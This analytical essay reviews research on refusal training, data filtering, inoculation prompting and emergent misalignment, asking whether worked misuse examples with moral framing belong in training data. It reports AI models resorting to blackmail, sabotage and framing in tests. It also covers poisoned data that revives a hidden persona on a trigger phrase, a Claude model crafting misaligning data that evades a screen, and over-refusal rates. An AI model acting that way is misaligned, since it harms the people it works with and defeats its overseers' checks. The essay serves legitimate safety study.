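Dangerous technical questions are harder to tell from harmless ones than insults are from polite remarks. A virologist working on a vaccine and someone planning an attack may ask about the same virus in much the same words. Ordinary refusal training works poorly for such questions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, explain that the model picks up cues from the harmful questions in its training data, including some that are harmless in themselves. If most of the refused questions mention viruses, for instance, the word "virus" may start to trigger refusals.

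Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it also learns the answers it must not give. Their method, Token Inoculation, adapts inoculation prompting, in which developers request a bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't show it when nobody requests it. It has two stages:

1. The researchers continue the pretraining of an existing model on biology papers. They put a special marker before each sentence that an automatic score rates as hazardous, which comes to about 40% of the sentences.
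2. They fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed before each answer. They also train it to refuse 500 of the same questions when the marker is absent, and mix in about 7,000 ordinary examples.

The model never learns to write the marker, and the company running the model leaves the marker out when serving the public, in which case the model should refuse. The researchers compared this with plain refusal training, which used the same refusals and ordinary examples but none of the hazardous answers. Their main model was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters.

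| Version of Qwen2.5-14B | Hazardous biology | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU, an unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The first column gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, so lower is better. The general score averages ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model can score below the 25% expected from guessing.

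Lee and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in one score, the harmonic mean 2SU / (S + U), where S is the share of hazardous accuracy that a method removed and U is the share of ordinary virology accuracy that it kept. Token Inoculation scored 0.83, with S about 0.77 and U about 0.90. Plain refusal training averaged 0.42, and its results varied widely between runs. Token Inoculation also had the best combined score on the four other models they tested.

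The clearest difference was in over-refusal. Of 166 ordinary virology questions, the model with plain refusal training refused 97, and the model with Token Inoculation refused 33.

The researchers looked for the reason in the model's activations just before it answered. They placed every question on an axis running roughly from ordinary virology to hazardous biology. The two groups overlapped, with 43% of the virology questions falling within the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. After plain refusal training, the model was equally likely to refuse a virology question and a hazardous question at the same point on the axis. After Token Inoculation, the refusal rate rose along the axis to 100% for hazardous questions but only to about a third for virology questions. The researchers conclude that Token Inoculation taught the model to refuse according to the answer it would give, whereas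 plain refusal training taught it to react to what the question resembled.

They then tested whether more knowledge makes refusals more selective. They defined selectivity as 1 − (refusal rate on virology / refusal rate on hazardous biology), so a model that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. They varied the share of the 2,000 hazardous questions that came with a correct answer from 30% to 100%, and changed nothing else, including the refusals. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge, as measured with the marker present, refused more selectively. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match in order. When answers of about 84 words replaced the multiple-choice letters, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 runs.

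### What Token Inoculation leaves unproved

These results support premise 2 less than they first appear to. The model that received plain refusal training started from the same original model, which scored 79.2% on hazardous biology, so it also knew the subject. Its fine-tuning didn't include predicting the hazardous answers. The comparison shows that a model can know a subject well and still refuse clumsily, and that a particular kind of later training helps. It doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never been trained on text about hazardous biology.

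The experiment with correct and incorrect answers has a related problem. The models that retained less knowledge had more training on wrong answers, and being taught falsehoods about a subject may affect refusals differently from never having studied it.

In the main experiments, the hazardous "answer" was a single letter. The question supplied the options, and the model had to learn which one was correct. That is some knowledge, but it is far from the connected account of a crime that a worked misuse example would contain.

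Like the labels in earlier experiments, the marker is added to existing text and contains no misuse material or moral reasoning. If marking existing text is enough to produce selective refusals, there is less reason to write new examples of misuse.

The method does not remove the knowledge. When the researchers put the marker in the position reserved for the company running the model, accuracy on hazardous biology returned to 80.4%, slightly above the original. Typing the marker into a question didn't help a user and made refusals slightly more frequent. But anyone who has downloaded the weights controls both positions, so Lee and colleagues limit their claims to closed models that a company serves over the internet.

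Even on a closed model, plain refusal training leaks less than Token Inoculation. The researchers asked the models to write answers in their own words and had three language models check them for actionable content, such as procedures or quantities. At least one judge found some in 45.0% of the original model's answers to hazardous questions, compared with 6.9% after Token Inoculation and 3.5% after plain refusal training. On the 142 most hazardous questions, the rates were 8.5% after Token Inoculation and 2.8% after plain refusal training. Token Inoculation's advantage in over-refusal also narrowed in this format, with the model refusing 30.1% of the virology questions, compared with 48.2% after plain refusal training. A developer worried mainly about a catastrophic leak could reasonably choose plain refusal training.

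The general score of 74.2% may also make the method look better than it is, because an average over biology and non-scientific subjects can hide a large loss for biologists, who are the most likely to notice it. In a separate test under realistic serving conditions, the model refused about a fifth of ordinary biology questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. Its accuracy on non-scientific subjects rose from 79.4% to 89.2%.

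### Refusing a subject the model has barely met

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide the strongest evidence against premise 2. They used medicine as a proxy domain, a harmless subject standing in for a dangerous one, and pretrained models with 1.8 billion parameters on four versions of a corpus:

- The full corpus, as a baseline.
- Document filtering, which removed every document that a classifier judged to be medical.
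- Token masking, which left medical words in place as context but never trained the model to predict them.
- Token removal, which also replaced the medical words with a blank placeholder, so that the model never saw them unless the classifier had missed them.

After training the models to chat, the researchers taught them to refuse medical questions. The training data paired common health questions that people type into search engines with one-sentence refusals, and general instructions with normal answers. The researchers then tested the models on new examples of both kinds. If a model has to know a subject to refuse questions about it, the model with token removal should have done worst.

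It did best, refusing health questions at about twice the baseline model's rate with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The model with token masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline. The model with document filtering generalised badly, refusing general instructions almost as often as health questions.

Part of that last failure may come from the form of the refusal. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general instructions and lagged only slightly behind the baseline on health questions. Token removal still worked best, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the model refuses.

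The researchers explain why this doesn't contradict the work on toxic text. A model that has never been trained on medical words can refuse medical questions by detecting that the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxicity, because insults and threats consist largely of words that also appear in civil sentences. Filtering out abusive documents removes the abusive uses but leaves the words, so the model has to distinguish two uses of familiar words after being trained on only one.

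The differences between the filters fit this explanation. The classifier found medical words in about 77% of documents, so document filtering leaves a good deal of medicine behind. This would give the model patchy knowledge of the subject and no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words. Token masking also lets the model see the words, and it did not improve on the baseline.

A more direct test was also consistent with this explanation. Rathi and Radford found that simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could tell medical from non-medical text about as well with filtered models as with the baseline. But the classifiers were markedly worse with filtered models at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The test used very small models, with 61 million parameters, so the gap may be a different size in large ones.

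The drawback is that such a model can refuse all medical questions but can't easily refuse some and answer others. This matters little for the filtered models, which scored close to chance on medical exams and so could answer few medical questions well. It would matter a lot to a developer who wanted a model to refuse questions about weaponising a virus but answer questions about treating it.

The refusal test was also easier than the one Lee and colleagues set, because health questions are very different from general instructions. Nothing in the test resembled an ordinary virology question paired with a closely related hazardous one. Rathi and Radford showed that a model can refuse an unfamiliar subject without refusing everything else, but not that it can distinguish hazardous questions from similar harmless ones within a subject it partly knows.

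### Which case dual-use text resembles

The answer depends on how much of the subject the developer keeps. If all the dangerous material has its own vocabulary, and the developer is willing to lose that material, the case resembles medicine after token removal. The model does not need to be taught about the harm to refuse, because the whole area is unfamiliar to it. Some specialised work on pathogens might come close to this.

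The proposal keeps the neutral text, so the model can't rely on a topic being unfamiliar to refuse a harmful request. A model that has read the encyclopedia passage on caller ID knows what a displayed number is and how the network delivers it. When a fraudster asks how to make a false number appear, hardly a word of the question is new, and an engineer testing a defence may ask almost the same thing. To refuse the fraudster and help the engineer, the model must distinguish two uses of familiar words, as it must with toxic text and virology.

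Even a developer who filters will often end up in this position, because removing hazardous biology but keeping ordinary virology leaves much shared language, as the overlap between the two sets of questions suggests. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where developers care more about what the model does for its users than about what it knows. They still consider filtering safer for now because safeguards added after pretraining are so easy to defeat.

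Premise 2 is plausible for the kind of text the proposal covers. The evidence is mostly indirect, since it comes from work on abusive language and on a fine-tuning method. But the reasoning is sound, because a model can't distinguish two uses of the same words if it hasn't learned that one of them exists.

Recognising a harmful request and producing the harmful answer seem to be partly separate abilities. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched several post-trained models for the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers and least to ordinary ones. They set these parameters, at most about one in 100,000, to zero. The models then produced far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that normally get past refusals, but could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks.

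This finding counts against the idea that a model must be able to carry out a harm to identify it. If refusal depends on recognising the harm, the warning and victim versions of the caller ID passage might teach that as well as the worked version does. But the finding doesn't prove that a model can recognise a harm it never learned about. The altered models still had the knowledge, and a little further training on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. They also refused too often, for instance when people asked for harmless financial advice.

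Knowing about a harm also doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models harmful passages together with harmless tasks such as translation or summarising. Many of the models did the tasks, and for translation about half of the passages led to a harmful response. Telling the models to check for safety substantially reduced harmful responses, which suggests that some of them could recognise the harm but didn't act on it. It isn't clear that adding more examples of misuse to the corpus would fix that.

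If the engineer and the fraudster type exactly the same question, the model can't tell from the wording which of them is asking, however much its training text has taught it about fraud. It can only decide how to treat everyone who asks that question, and that decision depends on how much harm the answer could do.

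## How much detail a moral lesson needs

Premise 3 supports the proposal only if a model learns something from the steps of a misuse that it could not learn from a concrete account of the harm. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the steps. The nearest evidence, from ethics courses and from Anthropic's training of its Claude models, favours good reasons over closely matched examples. It does not rule out one serious argument for including the steps, which is that a model may need them to recognise a disguised request.

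### Moral content and operational content

An account of a misdeed can have moral content, meaning who acted and why, whom the act hurt, and what the person should have done instead. It can also have operational content, meaning how the person did it. The victim version has plenty of moral content but almost no operational content, while the worked version has both.

Suppose an editor deletes the steps from the worked version one at a time. The retired teacher still loses her savings. The caller still lied about who he was and exploited her trust in her bank, and an engineer who discovers the weakness should still report it. A reader can understand why the fraud is wrong without learning the steps, because none of the reasons depend on the equipment or software used.

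Some facts about the method affect the moral judgement. A fraudster who prepared for weeks shows more determination than one who acted on impulse, and a phone network's operator shares some of the blame if the network could cheaply have checked the number. But a writer can mention the weeks of preparation without explaining what the fraudster did in them.

Operational content also comes in degrees. A writer can say that a misuse is possible, describe roughly what kind of change makes it possible, or give the steps. The warning version states only that the misuse is possible, and the victim version adds little more. Evidence that a general description helps would therefore not show that giving the steps helps.

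### What cases do for students of science

Teachers have long used cases to teach ethics to scientists and engineers, and the results suggest that some kind of concreteness helps. A meta-analysis of 26 evaluations of ethics teaching found a modest effect overall, but the more successful courses were interactive and built around cases. A later analysis of 75 effect sizes from 30 studies of training in responsible research found that students gained much more knowledge when they discussed ethical standards and applied them in practice.

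A case about falsified data can describe the pressure on a young researcher, the lie he told his supervisor and the patients who suffered, without explaining how he altered the figures. The teaching literature has not settled whether it should explain that. *Engineering Students as Co-creators in an Ethics of Technology Course* reports a lack of rigorous research on case teaching, so it is unclear which approach works best for which goal. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* makes the broader point that courses differ so much in their aims and evaluation methods that their results are often impossible to compare.

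Across the 26 evaluations, separate ethics seminars did better than ethics teaching embedded in existing courses. This is some evidence against the proposal, which would embed the ethics in technical text. But the comparison is between different courses, so the seminars may have done better for another reason, such as having more time for discussion.

These results apply only loosely to language models, because students argue about cases with each other and with a teacher, while a model in pretraining only learns to predict the next token better. Still, a chemistry student in an ethics seminar already knows a good deal of chemistry, so the teacher has little need to supply it. A model trained on the neutral technical text would be in a similar position, and this similarity seems important.

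### Reasons against demonstrations

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison, using models, in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to correct a fault in Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. In fictional tests that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, it resorted an average of 22% of the time to blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

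The researchers first generated situations much like the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted the temptation. For a second set, they told the assistant to think carefully about its role and to act openly and within established rules, then removed those instructions from the transcripts before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets, but it often just ignored the bad option in the first and was more likely to reason about its ethics and values in the second.

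A third set, "difficult advice", was quite unlike the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as how to arbitrate a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Rate of misbehaviour |
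|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | 3 million tokens | 19% |

The results were similar when the researchers cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between the first two sets. The advice data is the strongest evidence against premise 3. It looked least like the tests, but training on it matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. At least for this kind of conduct, a model can learn to avoid a wrong without training on examples of it.

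Kutasov and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model on documents about the constitution together with fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In *Alignment Pretraining*, each story of good conduct contained both an example and a reason, so nobody could tell which improved the model. The comparison in the table suggests that the reasons produced much of the improvement, but that comparison comes from a later stage of training.

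What counts as a reason is less clear here. The extra instructions recommended particular values, including openness and deference to human decisions, and the second set may have worked because it taught those values. The last row of the table is also puzzling. Before the final rewrite, the answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained some ethical reasoning, yet they hardly helped. The rewrite may have improved the reasoning or only brought the answers closer to the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that teaching principles and demonstrating good behaviour together works best, so their results are not evidence against examples as such.

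Anthropic had already made a similar change to the constitution in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that the company was moving from a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, towards explanations. A spokesperson told her that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. A worked misuse example could have the same weakness, since it explains one fraud in detail and the next fraudster may use a different method. However, a company's rationale for its own decision is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

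An important limit of the experiments is that they measured what the model did on its own initiative, in situations where the wrong was usually easy to see. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model planning blackmail wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that the stakes were high. It had already recognized the wrong, so the training only had to change what it did next. When a model helps a fraudster who has disguised his request, it may not recognize the fraud at all, and better moral reasoning may do little about that.

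### A warning published without the recipe

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses machine learning to design possible drugs, had to decide how much detail to put into a published warning. A Swiss government laboratory that studies protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak at a conference about how others might misuse such technology. The company's software normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. For the talk, the researchers made it reward toxicity instead.

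In less than six hours, the software generated about 40,000 molecules. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) described the result but withheld the details of the approach from readers, though the journal's reviewers could see them. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

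Readers still learned the main lesson. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational methods in cancer research, says that the demonstration established how easily someone could redirect drug-design software towards harm. Nobody had made or tested the new molecules, so it did not establish that they were toxic. The review locates the danger in the redirection, which readers could understand from a sentence about what the software rewards. Urbina and colleagues also did not need the details to recommend controlled access to models, a hotline for reporting misuse, and more ethical training for science students, especially in computing. They later briefed the White House's science policy office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

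The researchers had spent decades building models to improve health, and had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, but they write that the thought of misuse "had never struck us". They had the technical knowledge but had not drawn the moral lesson from it. A conference invitation that raised the question was enough to change that, but they were experts who could fill in the rest. A capable model with broad technical training might manage the same, while a small one might need more help.

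Most of the critics thought the paper overstated the danger. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without better evidence. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) argued that specialists already knew that anyone could repurpose such software to cause harm. He thought a real threat from AI-designed chemical weapons was very unlikely, and worried that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hampered research without protecting anyone.

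The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in a Japan Times column (2022), doubted that anyone needs a new compound to cause havoc when known ones exist. Chris Bassil wrote in Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* that the obstacles that keep AI from delivering miracle drugs also make new poisons harder to develop. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought the researchers were right to stop once they had shown a potential threat.

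These critics disputed how likely the misuse was, and none objected that the missing details made it hard to see why it would be wrong. Publishing the details of the software wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the open question was whether the molecules would work as weapons, and answering it would have meant making them. The critics corrected the impression with general facts about how far a predicted molecule is from a usable weapon.

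A training corpus also needs that kind of correction, so that alarming stories don't make a model wary of honest chemists. A writer can include it without giving the steps.

von Csefalvay also doubted that lectures on ethics would stop a determined adversary. He is probably right, but the proposal would educate the assistant that the adversary asks for help, and an assistant that recognises the request and declines is at least an obstacle.

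### Disguised requests

The best argument for including the steps is that people who want help with a crime rarely announce it. A fraudster might say that he is testing a call centre's phone system, or split his project into several questions that each look harmless. A model trained only on the lesson that criminals fake numbers and victims suffer may not flag any of these questions, while one also trained on the steps could detect that together they add up to fraud. Claude's difficulty applying general guidelines to new situations gives this argument some support, as does Lee and colleagues' finding that models with more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively.

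A bare warning does give a model little to go on, as the argument holds, but recognising a fraud depends on its signs, which are often different from its steps. A bank clerk can learn to be wary when a customer is hurrying to move her savings because someone phoned her, and the clerk doesn't need to know how the caller changed the number. The victim version contains the signs a victim would see, including the bank's name on the display, the sudden emergency and the instruction to move money. But a fraudster's questions to an assistant look different, and the teacher's story contains little about them.

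The signs of misuse are hardest to separate from the steps for carrying it out when someone has split a project into parts. To recognise the parts, a model has to know at least in outline what the whole project requires. That outline is fairly harmless for caller ID fraud, but for a chemical weapon it might itself be sensitive. The more specialised the misuse, the more useful the outline would be to someone with bad intentions. The argument for including detail is therefore stronger in the subjects where detail is most dangerous.

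In some subjects, knowing the steps would not help a model much even to recognize misuse. Fabio Urbina told Scientific American that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The company had already used its software to look for medicines that act on the same target in the body as VX, which can help treat Alzheimer's disease. When honest and harmful projects share most of their steps, a model can't use those steps to tell them apart. This exercise differed in its aim of rewarding toxicity, and Urbina and colleagues did publish that aim.

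An experiment on an invented or harmless subject could settle much of this. Researchers would train separate copies of one model on the neutral, warning, victim and worked versions of the same technical text. The victim and worked versions would have the same moral explanation and the same length, so that they differed only in the steps. After identical post-training, each model would receive disguised requests of kinds that its training text had not covered, mixed with honest requests in nearly the same words. Researchers would compare models that refuse the same small share of honest requests, because a model could refuse every disguised request by refusing everything.

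If models trained on the worked version caught clearly more of the disguised requests, premise 3 would have the support it now lacks. If models trained on the victim version did as well, with or without an added description of the signs, the steps would be unnecessary. The researchers would also have to repeat the test with larger models. If the worked version's advantage shrank as models became better at inferring the steps, the worked examples would help least in the most capable models.

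## Does the moral frame stay attached to the knowledge?

Suppose the steps in a worked example do teach a model something useful. The proposal then depends on premise 4, that someone who draws the knowledge out of the model gets the moral framing with it. Nothing in the training objective guarantees this. Take a document that explains a technology (N), gives the steps for misusing it (S) and then condemns the misuse (F). A model that writes from left to right assigns the last two parts the probability

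p(S, F | N) = p(S | N) × p(F | N, S).

Training on the document raises both factors, but a fraudster needs only the first and can cut off the output when the steps end. If the condemnation comes before the steps, training instead raises p(F | N) and p(S | N, F). The model then learns to give the steps after a condemnation, but this doesn't determine what it does when a request contains none.

The moral frame can fail because the model never learns it, because the model recalls it only in response to narrow cues such as the wording of the training text, or because later training removes it. Tests can distinguish these failures. If the model never learned the frame, its answers don't reflect it even on prompts copied from the training text. If recall depends on narrow cues, its answers reflect the frame on those prompts but not on others. If later training removed the frame, its answers reflect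 it before that training but not after.

Most of the relevant experiments use fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small dataset. None of them adds moral framing to technical text about misuse, but several keep the harmful content fixed and change only the words around it.

### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant answering ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant never mentioned the flaws. The resulting models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). This discovery became known as emergent misalignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time,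 and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the spread. A model can represent the narrow lesson (behave badly in one kind of task), but the general lesson achieves a lower loss and is more robust to disturbance.

Betley's team also ran a control that bears directly on premise 4. They kept the insecure code the same but changed the requests, so that each user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers' explanation was that the reason made the assistant's conduct innocent, so the examples no longer implied that the assistant had bad intentions.

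This is the best evidence in this literature that a few words of context can change what a model learns from harmful content. The context stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects, but the models still learned to write insecure code. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the educational version wrote such code about as often as models trained on the original.

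The teaching requests also excused the assistant, whereas the proposed moral frame condemns the fraudster. The writer of a worked misuse example sets out the steps of a fraud too, and is presumably in the right. A model could learn from many such documents that a responsible author explains how to commit a fraud as long as he condemns it, and it would then give a fraudster the steps along with a lecture.

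Preventing emergent misalignment is also different from preventing misuse. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiments, one of the researchers said the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests. Its character had worsened in other ways, but it did not behave like a jailbroken model, whose refusals someone has bypassed.

Later tests showed that the educational control was less free of misalignment than it had first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same data seven times, and the resulting models showed close to zero misalignment on the standard test questions. They then wrapped each question in a few sentences about preparing materials for a class, which even stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Misaligned answers rose to an average of 7.1%. One such answer, to a question about gender roles, was that women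 belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone was not the cause.

GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%. Tan's group had seen a small effect of the same kind when they told their models only that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class. In these cases, the models' good behaviour depended on the absence of the context that had made the training data safe.

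### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Tan's group and another team independently developed a method that uses this kind of context deliberately, and both published it in October 2025 as inoculation prompting. When training examples teach something useful together with something unwanted, the developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted part during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

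In Tan's simplest test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded the training examples, the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. One sentence calling the model a malicious, evil assistant also prevented most of the emergent misalignment in models trained on three datasets, including the insecure code.

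Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising to the model. The training loss for a token is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the model's raw score for that token has size 1 − p. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.9, the push towards Spanish falls from 0.95 to 0.1. The model has little left to learn about Spanish, so its behaviour without the instruction changes little. Consistent with this explanation, instructions that described the bad behaviour worked on the insecure code, but a placebo of similar length and style did not.

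Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four problems: code that cheats on its tests, reliance on a false pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery of users who make mistakes in arithmetic, and abusive replies on a forum. It reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally protected better against it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, the method was sensitive to wording. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was right worked much better against flattery than one to "respond" as if it was.

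A moral preface appears to do the opposite of an inoculation prompt. An inoculation prompt requests the bad behaviour, which makes the text that follows expected. A preface that condemns fraud might make instructions for fraud less expected, so the model would have to change more to fit them. In *Inoculation prompting*, an online discussion of Wichers's results, a project member argued that the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, not by making the instructions match the data. By that argument, a preface that calls for good behaviour gives no protection.

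This argument is suggestive but not decisive. Journalists and historians often describe a crime in detail and condemn it in the same article, so a model trained on many such articles may not treat the combination as unusual. A model at the start of pretraining also has no settled expectations for a preface to affect, whereas the inoculation experiments began with models that could already interpret the instruction. When Wichers's group used a base model that did not follow instructions well, their rule for choosing good instructions stopped working.

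### What an irrelevant sentence can do

Riché and Warncke (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Removing any fixed sentence that appeared throughout training could weaken the learned behaviour, because the model may have tied it to that sentence. They call this conditionalization. A trait is conditional on a pattern if the model shows it much more strongly with that pattern than across varied prompts without it.

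To check, they repeated seven of the published set-ups with sentences unrelated to the behaviour, such as a fact about the planet Venus or a statement that the assistant was a perfume designer in New York. These sentences suppressed some of the trained traits strongly in one set-up and moderately in four. In the experiment on Spanish and capitals, the unrelated sentences made the traits spread more, and the remaining set-up was inconclusive. In a few cases, an unrelated sentence worked as well as a real inoculation prompt.

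Riché and Warncke also replaced the single fixed instruction with thousands of paraphrases, so that the model could not tie what it learned to one exact wording. This usually restored the useful trait, but it often restored the unwanted one too. With the insecure code, paraphrasing eliminated the benefit of inoculation.

These results conflict with Tan's experiments, in which the placebo failed, and with Wichers's finding that unrelated instructions did much worse than relevant ones. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and only one training run for each data point, and they accept that genuine inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* supports that view with tests on three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of which had received alignment pretraining. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment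 from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in all three, and prompts that requested the bad trait worked better than placebos. So the meaning of the words matters, but part of the measured effect can come from the mere presence of a repeated phrase, and the size of that part varies between set-ups.

A developer who tested a moral preface would face the same ambiguity. Suppose the preface has standard wording, and a model trained with it refuses to discuss caller ID fraud. The model may have learned the moral point, or it may have learned to give the steps for the fraud only when the preface is present. In the second case, a user who typed something like the preface could get the model to produce the steps.

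An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows that such a trigger can even be an instruction against the behaviour. They trained GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and inoculated it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Asked its name in that format, the inoculated model almost never answered "Hitler", compared with 31% of the time for models without inoculation. When the inoculation prompt was restored, the inoculated model gave that answer nearly 100% of the time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. By analogy, a sentence forbidding fraud could become a cue for explaining it. This is a risk rather than a general rule, because with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording triggered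 the persona.

Explanations may reduce the risk. Dubiński's group trained another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the researchers used that prompt again at test time, 18.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers included written reasoning about why a wrong answer was appropriate. Most of that improvement did not require the model to train on the reasons, because the rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the empty tags around it.

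Varying the frame is an easy precaution. The individually written reflections in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* avoid the weakness of a standard preface. A fair test of the proposal would also need a control corpus in which an irrelevant passage replaces the moral one.

### Misuse examples in a mostly harmless corpus

Worked misuse examples would make up a small part of any real corpus, so the harmless remainder might dilute any harm they do. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and also by training on the insecure code first and then on the conversations. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers to the same questions with and without an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding data.

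| Fine-tuning data | Model | Ordinary questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |

Mixing hid the bad behaviour from ordinary tests, but much of it still appeared when the cue was present. Training on good conversations afterwards removed nearly all of it. Developers can use such training to correct a fault, but it applies equally to good behaviour that somebody wants to remove. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the insecure-code effect as narrow fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety alignment. In *Safety Pretraining*, even harmless mathematics training weakened refusals, and Wichers's group saw early signs that inoculation protects less well with longer training.

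Two findings from late 2026 cast doubt on judging training text by reading it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write data to misalign a small research model while passing a screen similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded given enough attempts. The researchers describe the experiment as deliberately one-sided, and such screening is only one of several defences.

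Such failures do not require an adversary. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, ask why removing bad examples from fine-tuning data so often leaves the behaviour intact. For two faults, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, they found small sets of prompts where removing the prompts did not fix the fault but having a different model write the answers did. A developer would probably use a language model to write misuse examples and their moral frames, so the choice of model could matter as much as the text it produces.

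Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean text can strengthen the effect of poisoned text (examples that tend to teach a bad trait). When they fine-tuned a small model on poisoned examples that all shared a cue, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned when the cue was present, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones of the same kind that lacked the cue, misalignment with the cue present rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%. Clean text on an unrelated subject, school mathematics, did not produce the increase.

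They attribute this to the ambiguity of the poisoned examples on their own. The task and the cue always occur together, so the examples don't show which one predicts the bad behaviour, and the model mostly associates it with the task. Adding clean examples of the same task shows that the cue predicts it.

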